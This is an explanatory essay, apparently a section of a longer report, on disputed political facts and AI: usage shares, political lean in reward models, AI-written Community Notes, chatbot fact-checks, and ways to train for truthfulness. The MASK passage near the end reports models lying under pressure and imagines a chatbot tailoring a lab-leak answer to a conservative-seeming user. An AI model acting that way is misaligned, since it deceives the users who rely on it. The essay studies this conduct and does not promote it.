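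The question concerned "important issues facing the country", which are the issues people argue about. Someone could think the parties agree on 95 percent of facts and still truthfully choose this answer. Respondents were also judging other voters, and there is some evidence that Americans do this badly. *The Perception Gap*, a study of how well people guess the other party's opinions, found that people who post about politics on social media misjudged their opponents by 29 points on average, compared with 18 for those who don't. Only 26 percent of Americans said they share such posts, so political content on social media tends to come from a minority with a more distorted picture of their opponents. The study covered opinions, but people may well misjudge the other side's factual beliefs in the same way.

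Pew also asked those who saw disagreement about basic facts why it existed. Sixty-seven percent said a major reason was that partisans interpret the same information differently, and 53 percent said the same of partisans getting different information. The first reason is closer to a dispute over meaning than over facts. It fits the candidate and the governor, who used the same police figures to support opposite accounts.

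### How often people ask AI systems about politics

For an AI developer, the most useful denominator may be the questions users ask. Since 2024, several people have tried to count these questions, in each case using language models to sort them.

| What was counted | Who labelled it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Election-related use of Claude, 2024 | Anthropic | Under 0.5%; just over 1% in the weeks before the US election |
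| American conversations with Claude about politics and public record, April and May 2026 | Anthropic | About 0.5% |
| 4.30 million publicly released conversations with various chatbots, 2023 to 2025 | An outside academic | 3.9% |

The first row comes from *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described its own data. The second comes from Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, in which outside analysts used figures Anthropic had labelled and published. Politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Its share rose from about 0.4 to 0.5 percent in eight states that held primaries in May, but hardly changed in 22 states that voted later.

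Zu's figure is higher largely because his definition is broader. He counted a conversation as political if even one message in it touched on government, which includes asking how a benefit works or drafting a complaint to an agency. The Claude figure covers only conversations mainly about politics, with geopolitics classified as a separate topic. In the largest of Zu's three datasets, 3.3 percent of conversations were political and 4.8 percent of those concerned elections, or about 0.16 percent of all conversations. His classifier also tended to label too many messages political. In a test sample of 3,000 messages, human coders judged that 23 percent of the messages it had labelled political were not.

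The samples also differ. In the dataset of conversations that users chose to share by link, 18.7 percent were political. People probably share the conversations they find striking, so this sample isn't random either.

Anthropic has pointed out that companies often analyse usage to answer their own questions, while public datasets lean towards casual use. OpenAI and Google share some usage data, but Free Systems noted that it doesn't include quite the same information about politics. Google's *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy* reports that 40.1 percent of Gemini's government and civic use concerns licences, fines, fees and taxes, and 26 percent concerns "civic obligations & participation", so much of the "political" use of chatbots appears to be administrative.

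None of these counts shows how many users asked about a fact that the parties dispute. In Zu's data, 64.7 percent of political messages were requests for information or an explanation, and 9.4 percent expressed opinions or argued. Zu put requests to check a fact in the first group, so a question about whether an election was stolen is in the same category as a question about when the polls close.

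### Whether a small share is a small problem

There is a good but limited case that only a small share of factual claims is politically contested. Politics accounts for at most a few percent of what people ask chatbots, much of that is practical, and even questions chosen for their partisan interest usually produce modest gaps between the parties. A developer can train a model to be truthful about chemistry, tax deadlines and the population of India without taking a side in any dispute between Democrats and Republicans.

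But counting claims gives the question of whether an election was stolen the same weight as the height of a mountain, though only the first can bring a crowd to the Capitol. According to Free Systems, Facebook's executives used to point to their 6 percent, but many people still thought a small share of such a large platform could affect elections. AI use is also large, with OpenAI reporting about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. If politics made up the same half a percent there as it does on Claude, which nobody outside OpenAI can check, that would be 90 million messages a week.

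A small share of contested claims also makes bias easy to miss. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 factual claims, 20 of which divide the parties. On those 20, the chatbot always gives the answer that suits one party, but the evidence supports that answer in only ten cases. If it gets the other 980 right, it will score 99 percent. The developer would have to score the 20 separately to notice the bias.

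Which claims are contested also changes over time. In 1986, 37 percent of Republicans and 30 percent of Democrats correctly said how unemployment had changed over the past year. In 1988, the figures in the same survey series were 58 and 27 percent, so the gap grew from about 7 points to 31 under the same president (Roush and Sood list the results by question). Most Americans had no reason to hold a view about face masks before 2020, but within months of the pandemic's start, wearing one had become a sign of party loyalty.

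Some vaccines had divided people earlier, but others had not. Kahan compared the vaccines against hepatitis B and HPV, two viruses that can spread through sex. American states added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with little controversy. The HPV vaccine became a political fight after its manufacturer lobbied for laws requiring it for schoolgirls. Because the science was similar, Kahan attributed the difference to how the public first heard about each vaccine.

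After COVID-19 the dispute spread to older vaccines, though at least at first it was mostly about whether to require them. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who thought healthy children should have to be vaccinated to attend public school fell from 79 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2023, while the share of Democrats hardly changed. Yet 88 percent of all adults still said the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine outweighed its risks, the same as in 2019.

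This matters for AI systems because people ask them about health far more than about politics. OpenAI says that more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages concern health, according to The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health*. That is about ten times the share of American Claude conversations about politics, though the two companies have different users, and the ChatGPT figure counts messages while the Claude figure counts conversations. If a tenth of those health questions became partisan issues, they would be roughly as common as all the political questions.

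## What tests of language models add

A developer who wanted to stay out of partisan disputes could train a model only on facts that nobody argues about. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested how such training affects a model's politics. They removed the little political material they found in the training data, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, and had the models score political opinions. The models tended to give left-leaning opinions higher scores.

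### Reward models trained on plain facts

Fulay and colleagues used four collections of true and false statements. FEVER contains facts taken from Wikipedia, SciQ covers science, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that language models tend to answer falsely. The researchers built the fourth by having two language models write 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods. Each training example paired a true statement with a false one, and the model learned to score the true one higher. They trained base models of three sizes on each collection, and ran each of the 12 combinations five times.

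To test language models for political bias, researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. One pair on energy matched the left-leaning claim that investing in clean energy would create jobs with the right-leaning claim that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money.

In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements got the higher average score, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. The 12 results aren't independent, because the base models all belong to one family and scored the same statements. The pattern is therefore less decisive than it would be for 12 independent coin tosses, where at least 11 would land the same way only about 0.6 percent of the time.

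Fulay and colleagues also tested three reward models that other developers had trained on people's preferences between answers. All three leaned left, and the largest leaned furthest, but the models also differed in training data, so size may not explain the difference.

Reward scores have no natural unit, but developers usually train reward models so that the gap between two answers' scores, d, gives the probability that the first answer is better. That probability is 1 / (1 + e^−d), so a gap of zero means 50 percent. The table applies this formula to the gaps in Fulay and colleagues' regression, adding each topic's effect to the baseline. The conversion is rough because it treats an average gap as if it applied to every pair.

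| Topic | Chance that the left statement counts as better, after training on truthfulness data | The same, after training on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | 56% | 66% |
| Renewable energy | 53% | 70% |
| Climate change | 52% | 80% |
| Taxation | 49% | 47% |
| Death penalty | 46% | 62% |

By this measure, training on truthfulness data produced a slight lean, which reversed on some topics. The strong lean on climate change came from the models trained on human preferences. A figure like 56 percent matters less the more reliably the same model separates truths from falsehoods. It is a small distortion in a model that picks the right science answer 99 percent of the time, but a large one in a model that does so only 60 percent of the time.

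### Where the lean could come from

Explicitly political examples in the training data can't explain much of the left lean, because Fulay and colleagues removed them before the training that gave 11 left-leaning results out of 12. They searched the data with a list of political keywords, checked the matches by hand, and then had a language model look for political content in a sample of 1,000 examples from each dataset. They found some in about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of the other datasets. One SciQ question, for instance, asked what was mainly to blame for recent global warming, and the answer was human actions.

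The lean might also come from style. If false statements in the training data used words like "not" more often, and so did right-leaning opinions, a model could score those opinions lower because of their wording. To check this, the researchers trained a very simple model that used only runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the dataset of facts written by language models, so style may explain the lean there. On the other three datasets, its results bore no clear relation to those of the larger models.

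That check catches phrases but not tone. In some of the published pairs, such as the one about energy, the left statement is a promise and the right one is a complaint. A model that had learned to associate a constructive tone with reliable answers might therefore favour the left. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides, and it may also have made the left's statements more convincing. Fulay and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a systematic difference in style.

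Models trained on truth can't be moving left only because the evidence supports left-leaning statements more often, though people on the left may like that explanation best. Many of the test statements have no truth value. One pair, for example, sets a woman's right to choose an abortion against the view that abortion takes a human life and should be illegal. The differences between topics don't fit the explanation well either. If it were right, the lean should be strongest where there is a scientific answer, but after truthfulness training it was weaker on climate change than on labour unions.

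Fulay and colleagues suggest that models may pick up political associations from the general text used in pretraining. A model could learn, for example, that people who write in a scientific register tend to hold liberal views. Training it to reward scientific statements would then also raise its scores for liberal ones. Larger models learn more of these associations, which would fit the lean's growth with model size. A useful test would be to train the same models to favour the false statements. If the lean came from a link between truth and left-wing views, it should reverse. If it came from the test statements' tone or the base model's tendencies, some of it should remain.

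Later studies have mostly measured the lean again in finished chatbots instead of repeating this experiment. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with German parties' positions using the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that helps voters choose a party. The answers agreed more with left-leaning parties, especially for larger models, and changed with the language of the question. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested was economically left and socially libertarian, and attributed this to the training data.

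*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) attributes the bias to the goals of later training, arguing that the norms developers try to instil, such as avoiding harm, overlap with liberal principles. Santurkar and colleagues (2023), cited by Fulay and colleagues, found that base models moved left after fine-tuning, which is evidence that the raw text is not the only cause.

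These tests measure whether a model agrees with a policy, so a left-leaning score doesn't show that it gets any fact wrong. Fulay and colleagues' experiment has a similar limit, but training on SciQ, whose facts are mostly undisputed, still seems to have moved the models' scores for opinions. A developer can therefore affect a model's politics without taking a side on any disputed fact, and has to test for this effect separately, for example with paired statements like these.

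### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes offers a test outside the laboratory, because AI accounts have written notes there since September 2025 and people of different politics rate them. The R Street Institute examined the first seven months, in which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. Of the AI notes, 18.0 percent earned Helpful status, compared with 8.9 percent of notes by people. On political subjects, 15.8 percent of AI notes and 5.7 percent of notes by people did.

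Much of the AI notes' advantage in the R Street Institute's figures may come from the choice of posts, which would make the figures weaker evidence than they appear that machines can write corrections both sides accept. X offers AI accounts posts that users have flagged as possibly misleading, while people can write about anything. Li and Bakker (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Of the human notes, 18.02 percent reached Helpful status, twice the rate for human notes in general, compared with 13.07 percent of the AI notes.

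The 13.07 percent isn't a fair measure of the AI notes either. They usually came later than human notes, because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, and they received a median of 22 ratings against 51. The scoring formula pulls a note's appeal towards zero when it has few ratings. When Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher appeal than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18.

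On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes, compared with 1.6 percent of the human notes, and cited posts on X far less often than people did. Raters who distrust mainstream news may have been less impressed by the AI notes' sources. They may also dislike AI-written notes, which X labels.

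Ratings don't show whether a note is accurate. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that some AI notes were wrong, including one that called Donald Trump a private citizen during his second term, though raters kept these from appearing. The more common complaint is that the note wasn't needed, a reason raters gave for 50.6 percent of their Not Helpful ratings of AI notes and 42.4 percent of those for human notes. One AI account correctly pointed out that a public figure had been at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

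### Accurate notes that stay hidden

In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52 percent of all the Community Notes that earned Helpful status. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, describes how the writer operates. One of its models is a version of the chatbot Grok that they trained on what people had previously found helpful. So developers already train models on the judgement of people who usually disagree, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed.

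The rest of the system also steers it towards agreement. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a Helpful note, and the writer skips most of the others in the largest feed. Another model checks the ratings of the writer's notes every minute and deletes those that look unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three or four ratings. X also limits how many notes an AI account can publish, based on its record. An account can publish 50 notes a day if its Helpful notes outnumber its Not Helpful ones by 10 percent of its total, and 500 a day if the margin is 20 percent.

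These rules are a reasonable way to save volunteers' time. But if an accurate note on a disputed election claim gets a few hostile ratings early on, the system could delete it before anyone else has rated it. The rules also reward an AI account for avoiding divisive subjects.

In October 2026 DiResta described running into this problem with an AI writer she had built to correct rumours about the midterm elections. It wrote a note on a false claim that James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, had been in a mental institution. Other contributors had proposed more than a hundred notes on the biggest posts making the claim, and about 2 percent of those notes had Helpful status when she looked. Her bot's note had received five ratings.

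The bot also began writing about health to keep up its allowance. Its notes on harmless subjects such as the causes of body odour did well, but raters reacted badly to notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer. DiResta had approved the notes herself, so she isn't a neutral judge of their quality, but whether Talarico had been in hospital is a plain question of fact.

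She also pointed out a problem unrelated to politics. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often couldn't read an election office's own explanation and had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat it.

A small number of operators now have a lot of influence over what X's users see. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026. According to DiResta, X runs the six that dominate. Volunteers still decide which notes appear, so they can reject a slanted one but can choose only from the notes that have been written.

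The R Street Institute suggests adding AI raters, trained to represent different political outlooks, to work through the backlog. Agreement between the two sides would then be partly predicted by AI instead of reached by people. The predictions may also be poor. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tested language models on notes from the Chinese platform Weibo and found that the models' judgements of quality matched people's only weakly.

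### Chatbots compared with fact-checkers

Users of X can also ask a chatbot whether a post is true. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, examines the answers that Grok and Perplexity gave on X between February and September 2025. The researchers had human fact-checkers rate a sample of 100 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. Grok's answers agreed with theirs about 55 percent of the time, and Perplexity's about 58 percent. When the researchers submitted the posts to Grok through its programming interface instead, its rate of agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly lower than their rate of agreement with one another.

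The 64 percent is almost the same as the 63 percent for the freelancers in Allen and colleagues' study. Since the professionals differ about a third of the time, the comparison may not show whether a chatbot that differs slightly more often is making mistakes or taking a reasonable position that one of the professionals would share.

The two chatbots agreed only about 53 percent of the time, and in about 14 percent of cases one called a post true and the other called it false. In those cases at least one must have been wrong, unless they interpreted the post differently. Someone who asks only one chatbot can't see this disagreement.

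Agreement with fact-checkers could also overstate a chatbot's own ability, because a chatbot that searches the web can find the published fact-check. AI notes on X often cite Snopes, PolitiFact and AFP. Testing chatbots on claims nobody has checked yet would avoid this problem, but fact-checkers would then have to check those claims without using a chatbot.

### Which training signals need agreed facts

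A developer who wants a model to say true things has several signals to train on, and they depend on agreement in different ways.

| Training signal | What people have to agree on | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' verdicts | Who may judge, and how much evidence is enough | Another fact-checker would use a different label, or the verdict is later withdrawn |
| Ratings by people who usually disagree | Nothing in advance, because their agreement is the signal | One side rejects a true answer, or both sides share a mistake |
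| Scores on questions that later resolve | Which event or record will settle the question | Nothing ever settles it |
| Match between what a model says and what it believes | Nothing about the claim itself | The belief is wrong, or the measurement of it is |

Fact-checkers' verdicts need the most agreement. A reward model trained only on the labels can't distinguish false claims from unproven ones.

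Using ratings from people who usually disagree avoids having to choose a judge, and the AI notes show that models can learn from these ratings. But the models learn what both sides will accept, which isn't always what is true. On a claim like the one about Talarico, a model trained this way might learn that it is rewarded for saying nothing.

### An institution that judges AI statements

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed a more formal arrangement. Society would hold AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Institutions would evaluate systems before release and judge their statements afterwards. Evans and colleagues preferred this standard to a ban on lying because it is easier to apply. Deciding whether someone lied requires working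 out what they believed, and nobody has a dependable way to do that with an AI system.

The standard handles some of the hard cases well because it depends on the evidence available when a statement is made. A chatbot that said in 2020 that the coronavirus was probably not engineered would have done nothing wrong, whatever scientists discover later. Calling the idea that it was engineered ridiculous, as PolitiFact did, would have been harder to defend.

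The outcome then depends on who runs the institution. Evans and colleagues worried that political interests could capture it and use it for censorship and propaganda. If such a body had existed in 2020 and had relied on that year's fact-checks, it might have penalised chatbots that expressed doubt.

Some safeguards follow from the history of fact-checking. The body could publish its reasons, use judges from both parties, and allow a ruling of "unresolved". It could also rule only on statements with a clear answer in the records. That would cover most of what chatbots say but leave out some of what people most want settled. These safeguards would not satisfy someone who thinks no institution should have the job.

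### Scoring stated probabilities

Later evidence can settle some disputed questions. Suppose a newspaper claims that a minister saw a critical report before an important vote. The minister denies it, the parties take opposite sides, and a court will release the minister's emails in a year. A developer can ask a model now for the probability that the claim is true, and score its answer when the emails come out.

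One common score is the squared error, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Score if the claim proves true | Score if it proves false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | (1 − 0.01)² = 0.98 | 0.01² = 0.0001 |
| 40% | (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36 | 0.40² = 0.16 |

If the emails show that the minister did see the report, the model that gave the claim a 1 percent chance gets a penalty of 0.98, and the one that gave it 40 percent gets 0.36. If they show the opposite, the confident model does better. A single question is therefore weak evidence of which model is better, but a hundred questions are much stronger evidence. If 40 of 100 such claims prove true, the average penalty is 0.39 for always answering 1 percent and 0.24 for always answering 40 percent. If only one proves true, the averages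 are 0.01 and 0.16, and the confident model's low estimate was justified.

A model gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the probability it actually assigns. If that probability is 40 percent, stating any other number raises the expected penalty, so the score rewards neither hedging nor overconfidence. The developer only has to decide that the emails will settle the dispute about the minister, not who is right, and the two parties may well accept that before they know what the emails contain.

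If the court never releases the emails, there is no score, and training does not distinguish between a model that said 1 percent and one that said 40 percent. The question of COVID-19's origin may also never be resolved. A developer can train on questions that do resolve and hope that the model also gives sensible probabilities on those that don't. But questions tend to stay open because somebody is hiding the evidence or because it is hard to interpret, and a model that is well calibrated on election results and unemployment figures might be overconfident about such questions.

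The questions also have to be new. A model that has already read about the outcome will score well without judging any evidence.

### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

In principle, a model's honesty can be tested without an answer key. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It gives a model a task that pressures it to say something false. In an invented example, the model might act as press officer for a company that wants to deny a product recall, and answer a question about the recall. The researchers also ask the model about the recall in several neutral ways, and treat its answer as its belief if it stays the same. If the press officer's statement contradicts that belief, the model has lied.

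Ren and colleagues scored language models' honesty separately from their accuracy, which they measured by comparing each model's beliefs with the correct answers. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest, and many leading models lied readily under pressure. The two scores should have risen together if honesty and accuracy were the same thing.

A developer who doesn't know where the virus came from can therefore still test whether a chatbot tells Democrats and Republicans the same thing about its origin. If the chatbot puts the chance of a laboratory leak at 30 percent in neutral conditions, then tells a user who seems conservative that a leak is nearly certain, it has been dishonest whether or not there was a leak, and people who disagree about the leak could agree that it was dishonest.

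A model's belief is hard to measure. The neutral answers are also things the model says, so a developer who trained on the match between the two answers would reward a model for giving the same falsehood both times. Some researchers look for beliefs in a model's internal workings instead, but Fulay and colleagues cite work in which small changes, such as adding "not" to a sentence, disrupted these measurements. The test is safer as a check on a finished model than as a training reward.

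A model's honesty also doesn't depend on where its beliefs came from. Suppose one developer trains a chatbot mainly on conservative newspapers and another trains one mainly on liberal newspapers. When users ask, without any pressure, whether violent crime rose last year, the first chatbot says yes and the second says no. Both stick to their answers when a user pushes back, so both get a perfect score for honesty, but each will sincerely mislead some of its users about crime. Fulay and colleagues' results suggest that a slant can also arise without anyone choosing slanted sources, although they measured scores for opinions.

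When the two chatbots disagree about crime, police records and a survey of victims can show which is wrong, and its developer can then correct the belief. If the same chatbots put the chance of a laboratory leak at 90 percent and 10 percent, each can honestly report its estimate, and no evidence now available to the public would show which had learned from better sources.
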